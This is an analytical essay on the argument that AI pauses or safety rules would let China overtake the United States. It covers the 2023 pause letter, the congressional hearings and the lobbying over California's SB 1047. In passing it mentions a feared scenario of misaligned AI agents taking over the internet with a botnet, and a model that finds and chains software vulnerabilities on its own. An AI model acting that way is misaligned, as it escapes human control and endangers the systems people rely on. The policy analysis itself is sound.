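# The "China Will Win" Argument Against AI Pauses and Domestic Safety Regulation

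## What the argument says and what it assumes

The China argument is that the United States should not pause or regulate AI development because China would use the delay to take the lead. Politicians, companies and commentators have used it against proposals as different as a worldwide halt to training and a single state's reporting rules. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) lists it as the main argument against regulation in American politics. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed his remark from Reuters. Politicians in both parties share the fear behind the argument. Lawfare, a site on national security law, quotes the Democratic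 Senate leader Chuck Schumer as warning that an America behind on AI "will fall behind everywhere".

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Training one takes a great deal of compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres and is also needed to run models for users. American companies design the best of these chips, and US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, describes how Chinese developers get round these controls with smuggled chips, data centres outside China and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers also often release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers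 that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can download, run or alter them.

### The case at its strongest

The most careful version of the argument doesn't assume that the race has a finish line. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because only the order at the end counts. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 was indefinite because either side could always build another battleship, and the danger lay in being behind at any given moment. Prasad and Welch regard AI as an indefinite race. They warn that if China were the first to have AI that transforms an economy, its output could pull away from America's at a growing rate, and output has tended to decide long wars between great powers. Even a temporary lag could do harm. If Chinese leaders drew level with the United States but didn't expect to stay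 there, they might conclude that this was their last chance to take Taiwan.

Anthropic adds that the Chinese government could use the best models to automate much of the surveillance and punishment for which authoritarian rule has always needed people. It could also deploy new military capabilities within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built the equivalent first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it. Anthropic also expects advantages to compound, because more compute allows more experiments and frontier models increasingly help to build their successors. If so, a few months lost now could grow into a wider gap later.

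The argument also appeals to safety. Anthropic argues that when rivals are nearly level, companies feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments grow reluctant to regulate. On this view, a comfortable lead makes it easier to be cautious, and a rule that used up the lead could leave everyone less safe.

A reader can accept all of this and still favour regulation, because it takes more steps to get from "the lead matters" to "so do not pause or regulate". Anthropic itself concludes by calling for tighter export controls and action against distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he still asks for a slowdown and legislation.

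### Four premises

An essay on the wider AI race, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, observes that the reasoning looks straightforward but conceals several premises that need separate analysis. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, builds a legal critique on a similar observation. The China argument needs four premises:

1. Delay: the proposed measure would slow American frontier developers by a meaningful amount.
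2. No matching delay: China would not slow as well.
3. Thin margin: the lead is small enough for that delay to matter.
4. Stakes: losing the lead would be worse than the harm the measure prevents.

Take an invented case. The best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and Congress is considering a rule that would hold up every new American model by eight months. Chinese developers carry on as before. The arithmetic is

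new lead = old lead − American delay + Chinese delay

and it turns an American lead of six months into a Chinese lead of two. If those two months are dangerous enough, Congress should vote the rule down.

Changing any one of these assumptions can change the conclusion. If the rule required a week of paperwork instead of causing an eight-month delay, the United States would stay almost six months ahead. If Chinese developers also lost eight months, the lead would not change. If the United States had started two years ahead, it would still lead by sixteen months. Even with the original numbers, Congress might reasonably accept falling two months behind China if the result was some lost export sales and the rule prevented a cyberattack that would have shut hospitals across the country.

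In real cases, each premise is a matter of degree. A defender of the argument can say that the country could suffer even if its lead only shrinks. Anthropic, for example, wants a lead of 12 to 24 months and regards a lead of only a few months as a bad outcome. Counting a smaller lead as a harm makes the thin-margin premise easier to satisfy but the stakes premise harder, because the defender must now show that a narrower American lead, and not only a Chinese one, is worse than whatever the measure would prevent.

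Proponents often assert the premise about China without defending it. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that Chinese institutions would not slow down "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". A treaty could still bind them, or they might feel less hurry once the Americans eased off. They might also slow without choosing to, because a fast follower advances mainly by reproducing what the leader has already shown to work. If Chinese laboratories depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic believes, slower American releases would give them less to copy. The usual reply is that copying accounts for only part of their progress, so the gap would still close, but more slowly. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would push research into countries with looser rules. If China gained enough researchers or investment that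 way to speed up, the Chinese delay in the formula would be negative.

The argument's stakes depend on what the United States could lose by falling behind and what harm a safety measure might avert. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination. Much depends on whether AI could give one power a decisive advantage over every other, a thesis that *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* singles out for separate examination. On the harm a measure might avert, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. People who share that worry will weigh a month's delay quite differently from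 people who think it far-fetched.

### What "lead" can mean

The word "lead" has at least four meanings in this debate, and the United States does not stand equally well on all of them.

By a lead in AI, people most often mean having the best model. Anthropic ranks this first among its four "fronts" of competition because, it argues, model capability drives both the geopolitical consequences and the market. The other three are adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic transition. When people give a capability gap in months, they are describing a lead in model capability.

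Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, divides the race into compute, models and applications, and treats model quality as mainly a result of compute. On this view, the main concerns are chip sales and smuggling, and a rule on safety testing matters little because it barely changes how many chips a country has.

Others judge the race by adoption. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the largest gains will go to countries that get from invention to widespread use, and that the United States will not win simply because OpenAI's models outscore Chinese ones on benchmarks. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which is testimony to Congress, describes Beijing's goal as putting AI to work in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, rather than reaching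 artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

Winning can also mean wide adoption abroad. Leavy (2026), who opposes the slowdown, argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks China is already ahead by the second measure, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise suggests that leadership may depend on whose models and tools others build on, and adds that chip restrictions may make open models more valuable.

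Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* that once models are "good enough", the military advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. Estes thinks this can cancel out a three-month gap between models.

The premises have to use the same meaning of "win" throughout, and in practice they often do not. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five races, with a narrow American lead in the race for AGI and a far more precarious position in the other four. A pause on training directly affects the quality of the best model. Anyone who opposes a pause for fear of a better-equipped Chinese army, or a developing world that runs on Chinese software, still has to show that a few months' difference in model quality would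 lead to that outcome.

### Four kinds of measure

How plausible the premises are also depends on the proposal, and people in this debate regularly respond to one proposal as though it were another.

A mutual pause would halt frontier training in both the United States and China, with verification. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports on a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but agreed on little else except what a working pause would involve. Governments would ban models above some level of training compute, monitor high-performance chips to enforce the ban on their own companies, and refuse to export those chips to countries outside the agreement. Smaller models and the chatbots people already use could continue. Under a mutual pause, the two delays in the formula cancel out, so long as both sides comply. The serious doubts are whether Beijing would sign and whether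 it would cheat. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue, the supporter of a pause raises both doubts unprompted, while the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause, which the supporter is not defending. The campaign group Pause AI says it is primarily asking for a treaty that China would also sign.

A unilateral pause is a halt by one country or company, whatever others do. The China argument is strongest against this kind of pause, because delay is its whole purpose and nothing obliges China to match it. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed pausing AI development until Congress can create an oversight agency, so the restart would depend on Washington and not on Beijing. The effect of a pause also depends heavily on how long it lasts and who halts. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by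 at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific security incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That may well be true for the company, but if a second American developer is close behind the first, a halt by the first shrinks the national lead by no more than the gap between them.

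Amodei's wider plan does not fit neatly into either category. Under it, companies would slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. The plan starts with steps that one company can take alone, then moves to coordination among democracies, and then to coordination with China. The premise that China would not slow down too has to be reassessed at each stage.

Frontier AI laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, bind only the developers of the largest models. They typically require a published safety policy, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The argument over them is mostly about the first premise, delay. Astral Codex Ten estimates, based on answers from people who work in AI laboratories, that these laws add about 1% to the cost of training. Opponents answer that the burden comes from the number of laws; a technology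 lobbyist quoted in Lawfare says that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". They propose preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Future frontier laws could also be stricter. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which could delay a developer far more than a reporting duty does.

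Rules on the use of AI in hiring, schools or medicine work differently again. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required institutions that use AI to make decisions about people to assess it every year for discrimination, notify those affected and let them appeal. Almost none of this falls on the training of frontier models, so the delay premise, as worded above, barely applies. A version about adoption might do better. Astral Codex Ten argues that the China argument fails against frontier laws but takes the adoption version seriously, because small businesses and nonprofits may give up on AI rather than face the paperwork, and adoption is where China hopes to win. These rules are also meant to prevent unfair rejections for jobs or school places, rather than attacks with mass casualties. Whether that protection is worth any lost adoption depends on how hospitals, schools and small firms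 respond to the rules, which a comparison of American and Chinese model scores does not measure.

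## The 2023 pause letter and the first China objection

Worries about China had already shaped American debates on privacy rules and on breaking up big technology companies, as the forum post *Regulate or Compete?* describes. The first large fight over pausing AI began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from powerful technologies.

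The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Work on existing systems could continue. The letter also called for measures that would take much longer than six months, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm caused by AI.

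The letter does not mention China. "All key actors" presumably includes Chinese laboratories, which would make the proposal a mutual pause, but the institute did not explain how anyone would persuade those laboratories to join or check that they had stopped. The fallback of a government moratorium made this problem worse, because a U.S. order would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. A reader who expected the voluntary pause to fail could therefore reasonably interpret the letter as a call for a unilateral pause.

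The letter is dated 22 March, and the press took it up on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that it had more than 1,100 signatories. The institute had 27,565 signatures by early May and eventually listed 31,810. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the draft, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, signed too, though his signature did not commit any Chinese company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign.

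### Who said a pause would help China

The objection came on the day the press covered the letter. Mike Rounds, the senior Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, told reporters that unless the Chinese Communist Party showed evidence of doing the same, the United States would be "restricting our ability to move forward" for six months while China was not. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*, he said this would mean a "six months to a year disadvantage". He granted that the signatories were "really bright people" who would still allow work on existing systems. Jay Obernolte, a Republican in the House, argued more generally that "unscrupulous actors" and adversaries would keep developing AI whatever Americans did.

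Opinion in Congress did not yet divide along party lines. Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator, thought the country should be cautious. So did JD Vance, then a Republican senator, who said of Musk and Wozniak, "I'm inclined to agree with them." Lawfare reports that Vance has since raised concerns, as Vice President, about what would follow if America paused.

The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman also objected, tweeting that a shutdown "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up". In the tweets quoted in Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*, he referred to "our enemies" without naming China and compared a pause to delaying the Manhattan Project while the Nazis caught up.

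The best-known statement came from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. On 6 April 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) reports the rest of the interview, which people quote much less often. Schmidt thought the concerns about AI might be understated, and he worried about a "race to the bottom" in which companies release systems they don't understand. He wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails, because he thought a government response would be "clumsy" when so few people in government understood the technology.

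Schmidt had an institutional stake in the subject. He chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, which, as PYMNTS notes, works to strengthen American competitiveness in AI. He had also co-written a report, "Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?", with the Harvard professor Graham Allison. An essay in China Leadership Monitor criticises that report for concentrating on China's growing research and so exaggerating its challenge to American leadership. Schmidt therefore came to the letter with a settled view of Chinese strength, though that does not make his claim about a pause wrong. In the published remarks, he gave no estimate of how far behind China was.

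Some company leaders gave reasons other than China for rejecting the pause. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said he would not comply and preferred regulation. The researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun called the fears expressed in the letter unrealistic. They also thought a pause would be unworkable without government intervention, which they believed would do even more damage to competition and innovation.

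### What the other side answered

The institute replied within two days, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). One question was whether a pause would let other countries catch up. The institute answered that nobody "wins" by building AI that is super-powerful, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for others to catch up anyway.

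The two replies answer different premises. The first addresses the stakes by arguing that if the next generation of models might escape human control, there is no advantage in building them first. This will persuade only those who already share the fear, and it does not address a Chinese lead in models that are dangerous in more ordinary ways, such as when an army or police force uses them. The second addresses the thin margin, and it is the better reply because someone could check it. But the letter asked for *at least* six months, and the institute conceded in the same document that the measures it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer". Even if the second reply holds for a six-month pause, it may not hold for one of eighteen months.

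Pause AI proposes a treaty that binds China too, which avoids any argument about the size of the lead. But a campaigner in Washington then has to explain what the United States should do in the meantime if Beijing refuses. Pause AI can at least agree with Rounds's condition that there be evidence China would stop too, since a treaty with inspections is one way to get it.

The fullest reply from China specialists appeared in Foreign Affairs in June 2023. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote it with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. They wrote more about regulation in general than about the pause. They accepted that a crackdown which crippled American firms while Chinese ones flourished would be against American interests, but they didn't think China was in a position to surge ahead. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's large language models, the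 text-generating systems behind chatbots, were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

Much of Toner, Xiao and Ding's evidence concerned Chinese developers' dependence on foreign technology and research. Among the Chinese language models they studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made chips. Chinese laboratories also relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who slows down when the leaders do. They also warned that impressive numbers could mislead. When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0 in 2021, the press emphasized that it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but the count was inflated because the Chinese system combined the predictions of several models. Finally, they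 described how the Chinese state's own rules held its developers back.

Other reports from that spring agree with theirs. Baidu's Ernie Bot, a Chinese rival to ChatGPT, disappointed investors so much at its March launch that the company lost $3 billion in market value, although Prakash adds that Baidu later improved it. The same month, China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that China "must wait" for results comparable to ChatGPT's, according to The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower*.

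### The argument reaches the Senate

Rounds repeated his objection at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 19 April, three weeks after the letter. He said the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us" (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He asked three witnesses whether other countries could be expected to stop and what effect slowing down would have. All three opposed a pause.

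Two of them ran companies that did defence work. Shyam Sankar, of the software company Palantir, wondered "what is going to be different in five months and 29 days", except that America would have given up an advantage. In the same session he urged that at least 5 percent of the defence budget go to capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". Josh Lospinoso, of the cybersecurity company Shift5, expected adversaries to keep developing AI during a pause and the United States to lose its influence over ethics and norms.

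Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, testified that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to broker, and he doubted that Americans would know how to use one. Yet he wanted a licensing regime for large models and argued that guardrails were part of keeping the lead, because allies were looking to the United States for guidance. He considered the strongest argument for a pause to be that American laboratories needed time to fix their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models. If China is most likely to obtain a dangerous model by stealing it from a poorly secured American laboratory, training a stronger model before fixing that security could help China catch up.

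The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on technology held a separate series of six hearings in 2023 and 2024 under the title "Oversight of AI". At the first, on 16 May 2023, Altman agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that AI tools like OpenAI's should require a licence and that a new agency should be able to take it away. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* shows that Graham then raised China and told Altman that without doing something about it "you'll never quite get this right". Altman replied that there had to be some controls with global effect. Toner, Xiao and Ding quote his warning at the same hearing that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He still supported regulation, and proposed that morning that licensing begin above a threshold of compute or, better, of dangerous capability, so that start-ups and open-source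 developers could work without a licence.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. Using thematic analysis, Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, marked passages of one to six lines that expressed a view of AI, and grouped the passages into recurring themes. In the three most prominent themes, speakers described AI as a source of tremendous future benefits, as inevitable, and as a bearer of American values and power. Leach calls the third theme "AI nationalism". According to Leach, the industry supplied these ideas and senators adopted them, which made strong regulation look futile or un-American.

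The second theme was the most direct argument against a pause. At the second hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of those who wanted one, "I don't think it's going to happen." His reason was a gold rush among companies, not China. Two of the witnesses that day, Bengio and Russell, had signed the letter. Cory Booker had gone further in May, saying there was no way to put "this genie in the bottle" because AI was exploding globally. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, another signatory, replied that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as machines able to improve themselves. Marcus's reply is right when applied to a pause on new training, because GPT-4's existence had no bearing on whether anyone should build its successor.

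AI nationalism is a wider theme than the China argument, and examples of it vary considerably. William Dally of Nvidia wanted senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead", which is the argument in its usual form. Rijul Gupta, who ran Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-driven style of regulation. He worried that America would come to resemble China, which could happen even if it kept its lead. Senator Chris Coons was concerned that Chinese developers had to build Communist Party values into their models, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. But he did not treat competition with China as a reason to leave companies alone. He told the hearing that Congress could not afford to be as late in regulating generative AI as it had been with social media.

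Leach's study shows that these ideas circulated in the hearings, but not how common they were, because it gives representative quotations and no counts. Its evidence on who persuaded whom is weaker still, and Rounds had already made the China objection in March, before any of these witnesses appeared. The abstract describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and the text counts ten of sixteen as industry, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of those are labeled as industry and three more have a mixed industry label, which together is about half.

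### What people could have checked in 2023

The thin margin was the easiest of the four premises to test. If Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that China was 24 to 36 months behind, a six-month pause that China ignored would have left an American lead of 18 to 30 months. China could have leapt ahead, as Rounds feared, only if the two countries had started roughly level or Chinese developers had sped up dramatically during the pause. If by "disadvantage" he meant only six months of lost ground, he was right about the loss, but he needed to explain why a lead of two years was so much worse than one of two and a half.

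The estimate was rough. It came from conversations with Chinese researchers, and measuring a lag at one moment doesn't show how quickly it is closing. Later estimates put the gap in months, so the same reasoning can't simply be applied to a pause today. But the estimate was published with reasons, and Schmidt, Ackman and Rounds offered no alternative figure in the statements quoted here.

The objection assumes that a pause would have delayed American developers, but it was unclear by how much. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". If so, for part of the six months the pause would have stopped OpenAI, which had the strongest model, only from training it had no immediate plan to do. OpenAI could also have kept buying chips and preparing data. Companies still working towards GPT-4's level would have lost no time until they reached it. Six months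 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the delay to frontier development in the US, provided the pause ended on time.

Researchers could partly investigate whether China would have slowed as well. The observable evidence, on chip use and borrowed research, suggests that Chinese laboratories would have slowed somewhat with less new American work to follow. Diplomats would have had to find out whether Beijing would agree to stop. Matheny's doubts about verification deserve weight because he had worked on the White House National Security Council, but they were a forecast, not the result of a failed negotiation.

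Nobody could test the claims about the stakes, because both the institute and Ackman, who invoked the atomic bomb, were describing systems that did not exist. Toner, Xiao and Ding instead cited the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that turned out to be fictional. Those episodes are a good reason to ask for evidence of a rival's strength, but they don't show how much damage a real gap in AI would do.

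### No pause

The laboratories did not pause, and no government required them to. When the six months ended in September 2023, Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, called for every concerned party to take part in Britain's upcoming AI summit, with no "second-tier" participants. He also warned that the arms race risked global disaster. On the letter's first anniversary, the institute observed that companies had instead invested vast sums in infrastructure for training even larger systems.

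The China argument cannot be credited with this outcome. The letter was unenforceable, Pichai had refused on other grounds, and Blumenthal thought commercial greed alone would have prevented a pause. The argument gave members of Congress a respectable reason not to pursue one, but several were ready to consider licences and a new agency in the same months.

The episode also produced no evidence of what the United States would have lost by pausing. American developers kept their lead without a pause, as Schmidt would have predicted, but Toner, Xiao and Ding would have expected them to keep it with or without a six-month halt. When the calls to slow down returned in September 2026, neither side could cite a completed industry-wide pause as evidence.

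## California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Unlike the pause letter, it would have let companies train models of any size as long as they took certain precautions. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Before the veto, investors, companies and think tanks warned that the bill would help China. Nobody in 2023 could say exactly what a pause would involve, but SB 1047 set out specific duties over 26 pages, so readers can check which ones would have slowed American developers.

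### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar ones. In an early press release, Senator Scott Wiener's office described a model at the main threshold as substantially more powerful than any then in existence, so Wiener was legislating mostly for future models.

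The bill addressed "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

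Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats" (highly skilled, well-funded attackers such as state hackers). The developer would also have had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It would have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to run the tests and take reasonable care over safeguards. If the model still posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, the developer could not have released it or used it internally for much beyond training and evaluation.

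From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and could not have stopped employees from reporting violations. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model. The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order. A developer that broke the safety rules could have been fined only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The first fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the compute used in training, and later ones 30 percent. Penalties for cluster operators, auditors and breaches of the whistleblower rules would not have required any such harm, and a cluster operator's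 first penalty would have been at most $50,000.

Earlier drafts were stricter in several ways. A coalition letter published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected to a "limited duty exemption", under which, the signatories wrote, developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing that exemption in June. More changes followed in August, and Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, traces many of them to Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, notes that some advocates considered the result a watered-down compromise. The main differences between the June version and the final text were these:

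| | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | The attorney general, with a nine-member board to approve regulations |
| Proof of compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no criminal penalty for perjury |
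| Outside audit | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Independent audit every year, from 2026 |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
| Largest first fine | 10 percent of development cost, excluding labour | 10 percent of the cost of training compute |

Most of these changes made the bill easier to live with, although the audits would have begun two years sooner.

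### How opponents brought in China

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the fullest version of the China argument against SB 1047. His op-ed appeared in The Sacramento Bee, according to Khosla Ventures' *How a California bill could have national implications*, and in Government Technology as *Calif. AI Bill Misunderstands Path of Progress*. Khosla objected to the requirements developers would have to meet before training and releasing large models. He argued that no American law would make China follow the same rules, and that advanced AI in Chinese hands was a far larger risk than "the small probabilities of sentient AI".

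That comparison doesn't fit the bill, which dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and crimes and had no provisions on sentience. Khosla also weakened his argument about delay by calling the safety protocols "reasonable steps toward ensuring AI safety". If the protocols were reasonable, he needed to identify another part of the bill that would make America lose its lead, but he asked for "more surgical" legislation without naming one.

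Khosla had a financial interest too. Fortune (2026) reports that he was OpenAI's first institutional investor, putting in $50 million in 2019. The op-ed described him as an AI investor and praised an agreement between OpenAI and the federal AI Safety Institute, but it did not disclose that stake. It also accused "commercial interests who are behind in the race" of encouraging the bill. Still, he seems to hold the view sincerely. In March 2026 he told Fortune that the United States was in a "techno-economic war with China" and that he mostly agreed on AI with President Trump, whose other policies he largely opposes.

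Doug Kelly, the chief executive of the American Edge Project, objected to different provisions. Kelly (2024), in *States Play a Critical Role in America's AI Success*, wrote that the bill would impose heavy liabilities on developers, slow open-source AI and deter investment, and so risked "handing China an advantage". He cited Beijing's investment of $1.4 trillion in future technologies and its theft of $500 billion a year in American technology and trade secrets. The point about theft fits poorly with opposition to SB 1047, which would have required developers to defend their models against such theft. Kelly recommended New York's Empire AI programme, which invests public and private money in AI infrastructure, as a better model for states. SB 1047 included a similar plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though the legislature would have had to fund it separately.

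The American Edge Project's first tax return shows a single donation of $4 million between December 2019 and October 2020, and BizPac Review's *Facebook funds shadowy lobbying group behind op-eds* (2022) reports that Kelly confirmed the initial funding came from Facebook. He said other backers had joined since but declined to name them. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* puts the total from Meta (formerly Facebook) at $38 million over the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. Another $47.5 million came in 2021–22 from a source that the group did not have to disclose. Nobody has shown publicly who was funding the group when Kelly wrote about SB 1047, but Meta opposed the bill and was one of the developers it would have regulated.

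The group had used the argument before. Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* documents that in June 2021 the group listed five ways in which a package of House antitrust bills would let China win. Between February and June 2024, it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads against AI regulation. Transformer found that one ad described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation" and that the ads did not specify which laws they opposed. This history suggests that the group had reached its conclusion before anyone had written SB 1047, though it doesn't refute Kelly, who told Transformer that losing the country's technological edge would endanger its security.

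Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with $42 billion under management, took the argument to voters. On its campaign website, the firm claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for Californians to send, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) claimed more mildly that the bill would weaken America's global lead in technology. The firm's more detailed complaints were about start-ups and open models, which affect its business more directly.

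The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that bills like SB 1047 threatened "US hegemony in the AI race". Its main objection was that developers would have to assure "zero possibility" of hazardous capabilities before releasing a model. The final bill instead required developers to take reasonable care and prohibited them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, which allowed for some risk. The foundation's description better fits the coalition's reading of the early limited duty exemption.

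OpenAI made the least use of the China argument. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August and signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) objected to giving a state attorney general and a state board authority over weapons risks that it thought federal agencies understood better. Kwon mentioned China in only one sentence, writing that clear federal rules would "help the U.S. maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". This is an argument about who should regulate, and it would support a strict federal law just as well as a weak one. OpenAI also endorsed several bills then before Congress. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) made the claim slightly stronger, reporting Kwon as arguing that *only* a federal framework would preserve the advantage.

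### Start-ups, relocation and open models

Opponents made at least three other claims about SB 1047 that people often confused with the one about China. In Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, Midha, a partner at the firm, called the bill a "regressive tax" because large companies could afford lawyers and small ones could not. A start-up that trained models for less than $100 million would have had no duties under the bill, though it might have suffered if a larger company stopped publishing models that it relied on. Even if Midha was right, the bill would have favoured the large companies that train America's best models, which would be bad for competition at home without obviously helping China.

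Claims about companies leaving California have even less to do with China. Khosla said his green cement projects had moved to Utah to escape regulation, and OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The Texas Public Policy Foundation said that driving innovative companies out of California was "a feature, not a bug", and that Texas would welcome them. A laboratory that moves from San Francisco to Austin is still American and keeps any lead it had over Chinese rivals. Midha did predict that some start-ups would move to other countries, which could matter more, but he gave no reason to expect them to choose China.

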